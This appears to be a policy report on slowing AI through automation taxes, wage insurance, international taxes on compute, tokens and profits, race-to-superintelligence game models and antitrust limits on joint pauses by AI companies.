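Beraja and Zorzi estimated the size of the effect by fitting a more detailed model to the American economy since 1980, when machines and software began replacing routine work. In the model, half of the eventual automation happens within 16 years if automation investment is untaxed, but takes 22 years at the pace that is best for society. The tax that achieves this slower pace starts at about 5%, rises to about 7% over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

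The average benefit is small. Social welfare rises by 0.20%, equivalent to an extra $100 a year for a person who spends $50,000. Workers in the automated occupations gain 0.80%, or $400. Other workers lose 0.19%, or $95, and later generations lose 0.08%, partly because slower automation makes firms less valuable. So the theoretical result that nobody loses does not hold in the realistic version. The tax still closes more than half of the welfare gap between the two groups of workers.

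These numbers come from the final version, which the Review of Economic Studies published in 2025. In their 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi estimated a welfare gain of 4%, twenty times the final figure. In a news release about the draft, Olson (2022) reported that the speed of automation "should be cut in half", whereas the final version implies a cut of about a quarter. Anyone who cites this research to support a big slowdown may be relying on the draft.

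Both versions find that slowing automation helps even when the government already insures workers. The published model includes a progressive income tax and unemployment benefits worth 40% of earnings. But much of the damage comes through lower wages, which unemployment benefits don't cover because they stop when a worker takes a new job. Pay in the old occupation falls while people are still trying to leave it, and those who switch lose 18% of their productivity because some of their skills are useless in the new job.

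How well the estimate fits AI is uncertain. The model assumes that the pay gap between automated and other occupations takes 15 years to grow halfway to its final size. Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains from slowing down when the gap opened faster, as it might with AI. Their model also assumes that workers leave unemployment at the same rate regardless of how many others are searching, so it omits the extra harm that Davis and von Wachter found when unemployment is high. On the other hand, consumption in the model grows by only 5.3% over the first 40 years. If AI made the economy grow much faster, each year of delay would cost more.

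### How high a tax, and for how long

Other economists reach small or temporary taxes from different starting points.

| Study | Reason for the tax | Best tax | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow | About 5%, rising to 7% | About 25 years |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Older routine workers cannot change occupation | Above zero at first | Until those workers retire |
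| Costinot and Werning | Income tax cannot target the workers whose wages fall | 1% to 3.7% | May shrink as automation spreads |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | The tax code favours machines over people | 10.15% | As long as the tax code does so |

*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) finds that under the current American tax system, a steady fall in the cost of automation could make incomes much more unequal. A tax on robots raises routine workers' wages by propping up demand for their work. It most helps people in the middle of their careers, who can no longer move into other work.

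The main reason to end the tax is that young people can still choose another occupation. If the government kept the tax forever, good wages in routine jobs would lead new workers to train for work that machines could do more cheaply. Once the last workers who could not choose another occupation have retired, the best tax is zero. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the reason for the tax also disappears, because displaced workers eventually find new jobs and no longer need to borrow.

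In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2023) ask how much a tax on new technology can add to an income tax that treats everyone with the same earnings alike. Using evidence on how industrial robots affect wages, they find that the best tax is 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?* Their April 2022 draft gave a higher range of 3.78% to 6.42%.

They also find that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even as inequality rises. Their comparison with trade helps explain why. Chinese imports have affected American wages about as much as robots have, but they make up a much larger share of the economy, so taxing them would distort far more activity for the same benefit to wages. The best tax on trade is therefore only 0.03% to 0.11%. As robots become more common, taxing them also begins to distort more activity for the same benefit.

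Both of these arguments depend on machines hurting the lower paid most, but AI may hurt well-paid programmers and lawyers more than cleaners. If so, a government that only wanted to reduce inequality would have less reason to tax AI and might even subsidise it. Beraja and Zorzi's argument would still hold, because it depends on whether displaced workers can borrow or live on savings, but it would be weaker for the lawyers, who are more likely to have savings.

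*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) finds the highest tax on automation, for a reason that still applies after workers adjust. It estimates that the United States taxes labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, while the rate on software and equipment was about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. If a worker would do a task for $100 and a machine could do it for $115, a 30% tax on the worker and a 5% tax on the machine would raise the firm's costs to $130 and about $121. The firm would then buy the machine, even though the worker costs society less.

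An automation tax of 10.15% would stop firms from automating tasks where the machine saves them less than that, and would raise employment by 1.14%. If the government could instead set all its taxes on labour and capital at the best rates, employment would rise by 4.02% and no special tax on automation would be needed.

South Korea has tried something similar. In 2018 it cut its tax credit for large firms' automation investments from 7% to 3%, and the affected industries then installed fewer robots, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that opposes robot taxes. This suggests that even a small change can slow adoption, but it does not show that Korean workers were better off. Beraja and Zorzi mention the Korean approach as a way to apply their results, since many governments subsidise investment and could start by temporarily reducing the subsidy. They also suggest making firms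 pay severance or higher payroll taxes when they lay people off because of automation, which is close to Dimon's idea.

### Paying workers instead

If displaced workers need money, a government could give it to them and let firms automate as fast as they liked, which Beraja and Zorzi accept would be better in principle. To match the benefit of their tax, the government would have to pay the average worker in an automated occupation about $19,000 in wage supplements. That comes to $1.1 trillion for the workforce of 1980, and taxes on other workers would cover only about a fifth of it. The total is about forty times the value of continuing Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, at its 2022 budget.

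Beraja and Zorzi's comparison makes compensation look more expensive than it needs to be, because in it the government pays everyone in an automated occupation, including people who never run short of money. Under a cheaper plan, the government could lend to displaced workers and collect repayment only once their income recovered. This would deal directly with their inability to borrow, though the government would lose money on those whose income never recovered.

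Dimon said in Davos that Trade Adjustment Assistance "did not work", and early research supported him. An evaluation for the US Department of Labor in 2012 found that participants earned less over four years than similar unemployed people, partly because they spent much of that time in training. But the programme may have attracted people with worse prospects. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) avoided this problem by comparing applicants assigned to different government investigators, whose approval rates varied widely. Workers who got help because their investigator was lenient earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, but their annual advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade.

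Retraining varies widely in quality. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of job programmes in *What Works?* (2018) and found that the average effect was close to zero in the first year, then positive after two or three. Some American programmes do much better by training people for jobs that local employers want to fill. Lawrence Katz and colleagues found in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) that these programmes raised earnings by 14% to 39% in the year after training. But they screen applicants carefully and mostly serve low earners in their twenties and thirties, so a 55-year-old trucker might gain less. The people who run them also have to guess which jobs AI won't replace.

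Some of the most encouraging evidence is for wage insurance, which Amodei has proposed for AI. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a worker aged 50 or over who took a new job for less pay could receive half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. A trucker who went from earning $59,710 to driving a light truck for $48,770 would reach the maximum after about 22 months. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the next few years. The insurance paid for itself, because people with jobs pay taxes and do not claim unemployment benefits. It might work less well if AI displaced so many people that they could not find new jobs quickly.

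Plain income support protects people in that situation, but it does less to get them back to work. In a trial that Sam Altman helped fund, 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that, despite the large payments, recipients worked only about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group, but they did not find better jobs.

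Compensating displaced workers requires deciding who qualifies, which a general slowdown does not. Trade Adjustment Assistance required proof that people had lost their jobs because of trade, and Congress let the programme lapse for new applicants in July 2022. It would be harder to prove that AI caused a job loss. Two executives told Reuters in Davos that companies would use AI as an excuse for layoffs they were planning anyway. Wage insurance for everyone who loses a job would avoid the need for proof but would cost more. On the evidence so far, it looks like a better first step than an automation tax, whose expected benefit is small and uncertain. The case for a slowdown is stronger if layoffs come faster than a government can set up the insurance.

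### Whether AI is displacing workers yet

Few American employers have openly replaced workers with AI. The recruiting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 that employers attributed to AI (cited in Fore 2026, *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people*). American employers lay off or dismiss roughly that many people on an average day. The count could be too high if companies are using AI as an excuse, or too low if they prefer not to mention it.

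The clearest signs of harm concern young people in office jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared workers within the same firms to allow for firms that were shrinking for other reasons. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them.

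The damage seems to come from firms hiring fewer junior workers. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini followed about 285,000 American firms in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). Firms that adopted AI went on to employ fewer junior workers than other firms, mainly because of reduced hiring, while their senior employment kept growing.

Other studies find almost no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant change in earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. It ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale University reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived.

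These results can be reconciled if firms are hiring fewer beginners and keeping everyone else, because averages across a whole occupation would then barely move. But AI may not be the only reason for the drop in junior hiring. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same firm removes some of these influences, but a firm with too many programmers might still respond first by not hiring new ones.

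In March 2026, Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, which ranks occupations by how much people actually use AI for their tasks. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but they did find some evidence that young people were finding fewer jobs in these occupations. The exposed workers were more likely than others to be women, well educated and well paid. Anthropic has an interest in the results, though they agree with the independent studies. All this research predates the more capable agents of late 2026, so it may already understate the effect.

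If beginners are the first to suffer, Dimon's remedy, a ban on mass layoffs, would not help them, because it protects people who already have jobs. A firm that expects to need fewer staff but cannot dismiss any will probably hire fewer graduates. Wage insurance would not help beginners either, since they have no earlier wage to insure. Slower adoption could give students time to choose another career, as it did for young women in towns where telephone exchanges were late to switch to dial. A subsidy for hiring and training beginners would help them sooner, but like a robot tax, it should end before it attracts too many people into work that AI will soon do.

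## Whether AI should be taxed internationally

AI could shrink the tax revenue that would pay for wage insurance and hiring subsidies. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. If AI shifts income from workers to the owners of chips and models, a government could collect less even while the economy grows. Most governments could not simply tax those owners instead, because many of them would live in another country.

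### Why AI strains national taxes

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe two stages. In the first, AI does much of the work, but people still consume nearly everything the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also consume a growing share of output for their own purposes, so governments can raise little by taxing either wages or household spending.

In their model, the most that a labour tax can raise in the first stage, as a share of national output, is

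(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the amount people work responds to taxes. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, the ceiling is 46% of output. It falls to 18% when capital receives 80%, and to 5% at 95%. A government would lose revenue long before it reached the ceiling, because at an unchanged tax rate, revenue from labour halves if labour's share of income halves.

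Taxing AI companies' profits would not currently fill the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. The companies that sell them computing power or build AI into their own products are very profitable, but Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates for 2025 well below the official 21%: 7.9% at Alphabet, 3.6% at Meta, 2.4% at Microsoft and 1.4% at Amazon. Part of the difference comes from rules that let companies deduct the cost of equipment early, so they may pay some of the tax later.

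Other countries are less able to tax AI companies. Traditional rules let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a presence there, such as an office or factory, and an AI company can sell subscriptions without one. Even if it opens an office, it can transfer its most valuable assets, its code and model weights, to an affiliate in a tax haven. If its Kenyan branch sells $100 million of subscriptions and pays that affiliate $95 million for the right to use the model, Kenya can tax at most $5 million of profit.

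Multinationals and wealthy people were moving money across borders to avoid tax long before AI. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) reports an estimate that multinationals' profit shifting costs governments $311 billion a year, and that wealthy people's hidden offshore money costs them another $169 billion. Lower-income countries lose only $47 billion of the total, but that equals 49% of their public health budgets, compared with 9% for rich countries. The estimate comes from campaigners for a new tax treaty, and hidden money is hard to count.

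### What a government could tax

Korinek and Lockwood separate the normal return on an investment, which an investor needs in order to make it, from any profit above that. If investors will build a data center for an 8% return and it earns 30%, a tax on the other 22 points would not stop them from building. A well-designed profit tax would therefore raise money without slowing AI much. But excess profit is hard to tell apart from the reward for a risky bet that succeeded.

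A compute tax would fall on chips or on the calculations they perform. Korinek and Lockwood advise against relying on one in the first stage because it discourages investment. Their advice is about raising revenue, though, and for someone who wants slower AI development, discouraging investment is the purpose. They also note that such a tax could steer companies toward technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. The more serious problem is that a compute tax rewards companies for getting more capability from each chip. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up without faster growth in training compute, so companies may be able to gain a lot of capability this way.

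In the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' own capital. The best annual rate in their simplest model is about 4%, a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future. In a version where people are less willing to wait for later gains, the best rate is about 11%. Nobody needs to set such a rate soon, because the tax presupposes AI systems that own resources and decide how to use them.

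A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Many AI companies already charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a percentage tax to the bill, so a 10% tax would add 10 cents to $1 of tokens. The cloud provider running the model would check the token count and report the tax to the government of the customer's country. Argentina could then tax its own residents' use of a model running in Virginia.

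A company could avoid the tax by under-reporting tokens or by secretly substituting a cheaper model. Models also produce reasoning tokens that customers never see, which makes the true count hard to check. Irwin and colleagues suggest that auditors first test the count from outside, then charge a standard amount for each type of model if that fails, and demand access to the company's systems as a last resort. They concede that only the last method would work today. A firm could also run an open model on its own chips, so there would be no bill to tax.

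Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a compute tax because companies keep learning to produce the same text with fewer calculations, which would reduce the compute tax they owe but not the number of tokens. However, this advantage holds only if the tax is a fixed sum per token. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of the price instead, so the tax would fall whenever the price did, and cheaper computation tends to lower prices.

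They would also exempt business customers, to avoid discouraging investment. Neither a bank that replaced its call center with AI nor an AI company using its own model for research would then pay the tax. The remaining tax would resemble the value-added tax (VAT) that most countries already charge. A French consumer who subscribes to an American chatbot already pays 20% VAT on it, under European Union rules that needed no worldwide agreement.

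Korinek and Lockwood recommend building on consumption taxes because they fall on more than wages. In their model, a permanent 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth. People who live on AI profits pay the tax when they spend that income.

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise rather than a tax. An AI company would commit in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. A company that promised 20% of its yearly profit above $1 trillion would owe $100 billion on a profit of $1.5 trillion, or about $12 for each person on Earth. It would owe nothing until it made such profits, so the promise would hardly slow development. But once the profits arrived, someone would have to enforce the promise against one of the richest organisations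 in history.

| What is taxed | Who would collect | How companies could avoid it | Effect on AI's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | Countries where the company reports them | Moving intellectual property to a tax haven | Small |
| Compute | Countries where the data centers stand | Building elsewhere; using fewer chips | Slows development if the rate is high and widely shared |
| Tokens | Countries where the customers live | Misreporting; running open models privately | Slows adoption, but little if business use is exempt |
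| Windfalls | A fund named in the company's promise | Shifting profits; breaking or rewriting the promise | Very small |

American politicians have proposed several of these taxes. One bill would tax tokens and spend the money on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes a proposal to tax the energy that data centers use. Meanwhile, many American states exempt data centers from sales tax to attract them.

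Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies. The shares would go into a new sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund, as PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) reported. In theory, a levy on existing wealth does not discourage later investment. This holds only if investors believe the government will never repeat the levy, and a government that had just taken half of several companies would struggle to convince them.

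*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends matching each tax to a particular harm. For example, an energy tax makes sense for addressing a data center's emissions, while a consumption tax is better suited to replacing lost wage tax revenue.

### A compute tax with an untaxed neighbour

Suppose companies spend $10 billion a year on compute in one country, which introduces a 10% tax on that spending. Its neighbour has no such tax, but running the same chips there costs 4% more because electricity is more expensive. Privacy rules and the need for fast responses keep 30% of the compute where it is. The rest can move as chips wear out, a fifth of it each year. For now, the example assumes that total spending on compute stays the same.

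The tax raises about $1 billion a year at first. But companies save roughly 6% by installing each replacement chip across the border, so after five years only $3 billion of compute is left and the tax raises $300 million. If the departing data centers also paid other taxes equal to 5% of their compute spending, the country loses $350 million a year in those taxes and would have been better off without the compute tax. With a rate just under 4%, no company would have had a reason to leave, and the tax would have kept raising nearly $400 million a year.

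The tax has little effect on speed, even if the neighbour charges it too. If compute use falls by about 1% for each 1% rise in its cost, and compute would otherwise double every year, a 10% tax in one country leaves total compute across the two about 5% lower, a delay of roughly a month. If both countries charge 10%, total compute falls by 9%, a delay of seven weeks. Either delay happens only once, because compute then goes on doubling every year.

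A compute tax would have to keep rising to produce a lasting slowdown. To make compute double every two years instead of every year, the tax would have to raise costs by 41% annually, which means a rate of 41% in the first year, 100% in the second and 183% in the third. At such rates, a government might as well limit compute directly. International cooperation on a modest compute tax would mainly protect revenue.

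### How tax cooperation has fared

Countries have spent more than a decade trying to limit this kind of competition over ordinary profits, mostly through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries. By 2021, more than 135 countries had agreed on a plan with two parts, called pillars. Pillar One would let countries tax part of the largest multinationals' profits based on where their customers are. Pillar Two set a minimum tax of 15% on multinationals with yearly revenue above €750 million.

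Pillar One would have done more to share AI profits, but it stalled, while Pillar Two went ahead in dozens of countries. If a company earns $100 million in a haven that does not tax it, the haven can charge a domestic minimum tax of $15 million. If the haven does not, the company's home country can collect the money, and failing that, other countries where the company operates can. The haven therefore gains little by undercutting the minimum, because another country will collect the tax it gives up.

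The United States objected to other governments collecting these last two backstop taxes from American companies. In June 2025 the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, agreed to exempt those companies. The OECD (2025) welcomed the deal as a chance to fulfil the original aim of "establishing multilaterally agreed limitations on corporate tax competition". On January 5, 2026, the OECD announced that 147 countries and jurisdictions had approved a package to carry out the deal. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the companies were exempted because the United States already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

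Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, doubt this. The American minimum tax on foreign profits is 12.6% to 14%, and it applies to a company's total foreign income. Suppose a company earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in one and nothing in the other. Under the global rules, it owes another $15 for the second country. Even if the American rate were 15%, the company would owe only $10 more, because its high tax in the first country would offset part of the shortfall in the second, so it would still have a reason to keep profits in the untaxed country.

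American companies must still pay domestic minimum taxes in countries that have them. Milin and Georges, who write for a group that campaigns against tax havens, think the compromise is better than losing the minimum tax, since Congress and the Trump administration had threatened retaliation. The countries will review the arrangement by 2029. The package also treats research tax incentives more generously, which should help AI companies because they spend so much on research.

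The minimum tax still raises a lot of money. Ireland, which attracted multinationals for decades with a 12.5% corporate tax rate, expects €5 billion from it in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). But the tax raises nothing from unprofitable AI companies, and the exemption for American companies matters more for AI than for most industries because so many frontier companies are American.

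Digital services taxes address the first problem by taxing a company's revenue from local users, whether or not it makes a profit. They fall mostly on American companies, and the United States responded by threatening tariffs. In June 2025, Canada announced that it would rescind its tax to restart trade talks. Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure against token taxes and suggest that a group of countries adopt them together. The European Union's data protection law survived American opposition partly because companies did not want to lose so large a market. Governments have also asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

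Many developing countries would rather negotiate at the UN, where they have more votes. The General Assembly began work toward a tax convention in 2022 at the urging of African governments, led by Nigeria. Negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until December 10, 2026, and have three more sessions before they submit the text in September 2027. They are also drafting two protocols, one on tax disputes and one on cross-border services. The services protocol matters most for AI because it could give countries a clearer right to tax what foreign companies sell to their residents.

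Only eight countries voted against the terms of the talks: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States then walked out in February 2025. Its representative, Shrier (2025), called the convention's goals "unwelcome overreach" in *Statement at the Session for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* and said Washington would reject and oppose the outcome.

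The United States cannot block the text by walking out. PwC's *UN kicks off negotiations on international tax cooperation; US withdraws* (2025) reports that a simple majority can approve the convention and two-thirds can approve a protocol. But a treaty does not bind a country that refuses to join it, and members would still have to honour their existing tax treaties with the United States. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reports that more than 100 campaign groups and trade unions also object that both draft protocols rely heavily on those treaties and on the current rules for pricing deals between affiliates, the same rules that let a company move its profits to a haven.

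### Dividing the money between countries

Even a successful tax might not help the countries that most need the money. Sanders's fund would belong to the United States. A token tax would give each country revenue in proportion to what its residents spend on AI, so a country whose people cannot afford AI would collect almost nothing. A windfall fund could divide its money by population or need, but it would depend on companies keeping their promises.

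Suppose an American AI company makes a profit of $30 billion on sales of $100 billion, including $60 billion in sales abroad. If it reports all its profit at home, a 21% profit tax gives the United States $6.3 billion and other countries nothing. A 5% tax on sales where the customers live gives the United States $2 billion and other countries $3 billion. The United States therefore has a financial reason to resist taxes on use, apart from its objections to how the UN makes decisions.

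Amodei suggests paying for long-term income support by taxing relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. He also wants a coalition of democracies to coordinate economic support, because a jobs crisis can spread across borders. But each government would levy its own taxes, and he does not say how much of the money, if any, should go to countries without AI companies.

### One body for rules and taxes

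The best-known plans separate regulating AI development from taxing it, though some people want a single international body to do both. In Amodei's coalition, each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs". The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute covers training runs, chips and research, and the UN tax convention would have no power over AI development. Sanders comes closer to combining the two within one country, but he put his ban on superintelligence and his stock tax in separate bills.

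A joint body would have practical advantages. It could use the same records of who owns advanced chips and how they use them to support both a compute tax and a limit on training. With its own income, it would not have to ask rich members for money every year, and it could reward poorer countries for joining. A common tax rate would also keep countries from luring data centers away from one another.

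Accountability is harder to arrange. Voters can remove a government that taxes them badly, but not the head of a world AI agency. A national parliament could approve each change in the tax rate, but the agency would then be much slower to act. Shrier objected that even the UN tax convention, which creates no world tax collector, would hamper governments in setting tax policy for their own citizens.

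A regulator funded by a share of AI revenue has a reason to let AI grow. If the agency received 5% of AI companies' sales, blocking a model expected to sell $200 billion a year would cost it $10 billion a year. The US Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict, because it both collected royalties from offshore oil drilling and regulated its safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the government split up the agency, partly because of this conflict. A fixed inspection fee is safer, because the regulator receives the same amount whether it approves a model or blocks it.

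The last objection is that tax competition can be useful. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Power to Tax* (1980) that governments tend to tax too much, and that people's ability to move elsewhere restrains them. Under a single world rate, a company or worker could not escape a bad tax by moving. The compute example shows the opposite danger, that competition drives a tax down to the cost of moving. A minimum rate partly avoids both problems, since it sets a floor but lets countries compete above it.

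The International Seabed Authority is a precedent for an international body that both regulates an industry and collects money from it. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created it to regulate mining on the deep ocean floor, collect payments from the miners and share the money among countries. The United States never joined the convention, largely because of its original mining rules, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters. An AI body with both powers would need the same government's cooperation, and the AI industry already earns far more than seabed mining.

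Separate bodies for safety and tax could achieve much of what a joint one would. A safety agency could share its chip records with national tax offices, as banks already report foreign customers' accounts under OECD rules. Governments could agree on a minimum tax without giving the agency any of the revenue. If the United States then rejected the tax, as it has rejected the UN convention, it could still accept the agency's inspectors.

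## Whether one company or country can slow down alone

A country that taxes compute on its own may lose data centers to its neighbour, and one that slows AI development on its own may lose its lead. According to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, President Trump objected to pacing in September 2026, saying that the United States was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way", and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei thinks American companies can slow down together and still stay ahead. Whether a company or country can slow down alone depends on the size of its lead and on whether each side fears a disaster more than losing.

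### When both sides race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries trying to build superintelligence, each of which chooses to race or pause. A country that pauses puts safety first and may still win, though more slowly. In the model, a country that wins after pausing keeps control of its AI, while one that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

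A safe win is worth 1. Suppose that a safe loss is worth 0, because the winner takes everything. Loss of control costs both countries C, whichever of them caused it. Equally capable countries that make the same choice each win half the time. If only one races, its chance rises to 68% when the technology is moderately uncertain. Racing against a rival that pauses is therefore worth 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The model gives each country these expected payoffs:

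| Choices | Disaster costs 0.5 | Disaster costs 1.5 | Disaster costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races, rival pauses | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

If a disaster means a loss of 0.5, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get 0.35, although both would get 0.50 by pausing. If the loss is 1.5, they are in a stag hunt, so a pause holds if each trusts the other to keep it. If the loss is 3, a country does better by pausing even if its rival races, so restraint requires neither trust nor inspectors. Joining the race would raise the chance of disaster from 10% to 15%, and at this loss the added risk outweighs the better chance of winning.

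The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a question of trust when C reaches about 0.76, and pausing becomes the best choice whatever the other side does when C reaches about 2.2. If losing is less painful, with a safe loss worth 0.3 instead of 0, these thresholds drop to about 0.2 and 1.2. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI would therefore make a pause easier to keep.

Extinction would surely be more than three times as bad as winning would be good, but governments act on what they believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that official concern is growing, and cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

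Other researchers disagree about which column describes the real race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that countries will speed up as long as the advantage of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the problem is one of trust. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could provoke a war between great powers, as well as a loss of control. Anyone who expects such an advantage should therefore take these dangers seriously.

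### What a lead changes

Now suppose that one country is ahead and would win 75% of the time if both made the same choice. With the other assumptions unchanged, the leader should pause even against a racing rival once the harm from a disaster exceeds about 0.6. The follower should keep racing, even against a leader that pauses, until the harm reaches about 1.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower keeps racing. By pausing, the leader lowers its chance of winning from 75% to 59% and the chance of disaster from 15% to 6%.

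So a leader can have good reasons to slow down alone. The same numbers also support Trump's objection, since the follower gains ground and has less reason to stop than an equal rival would.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a competition between any number of teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its project avoids disaster equals its safety level. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, when a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

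In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added a risk of ε. These effects balance when s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If µ and e both equal 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 50%, and five teams would each choose 20%.

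If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader needs to be only careless enough to deter the runner-up from trying to overtake. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e, again up to 1. A leader far in front can afford to be careful, while one with a rival close behind can't. With µ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity 1, no knowledge | Enmity 1, full knowledge | Enmity 0.5, no knowledge | Enmity 0.5, full knowledge |
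|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

These are not forecasts, but they suggest that competition among five frontier companies is more dangerous than competition between two countries, so a law that held all American companies to one pace would help even if China ignored it. Publishing capability scores, such as the perplexity figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November and December, may do harm by showing companies how close their rivals are. But secrecy makes agreements harder to reach, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Ideally, companies would know that their rivals had slowed down but not exactly how capable those rivals were.

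In the model, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a hated rival. This leaves out the fear that makes restraint stable in the game between two countries, so the model probably exaggerates how reckless well-informed teams would be.

### What a company gives up

Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, or 30% every six weeks. If a six-week delay set that growth back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be 23% lower than without the delay. The real loss should be smaller, because customers can keep paying for the existing models. But they can also switch to a rival, and some may not come back.

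A company can make up part of this loss. In Amodei's experience, people take jobs at Anthropic because of its safety practices, and competitors become interested in those practices after losing a few candidates. He believes this "Race to the Top" works best when the careful company is ahead, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Rivals have copied the less demanding parts of Anthropic's plan first. OpenAI quickly accepted embedded evaluators, but its later proposal for capability limits depends on other companies agreeing to them. Google DeepMind's chief supported the September call to slow down, but Google's rapid Gemini 4 releases that autumn gave competitors little reason to wait.

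In an essay published before the September proposal, Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the chance to deliberate. The company expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

### Where competition law gets in the way

In the United States, such an agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harms, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output.

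Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might refuse to count safety. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding because it said price competition would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A judge might see catastrophic risk from AI differently, but a company that lost would have to pay triple damages.

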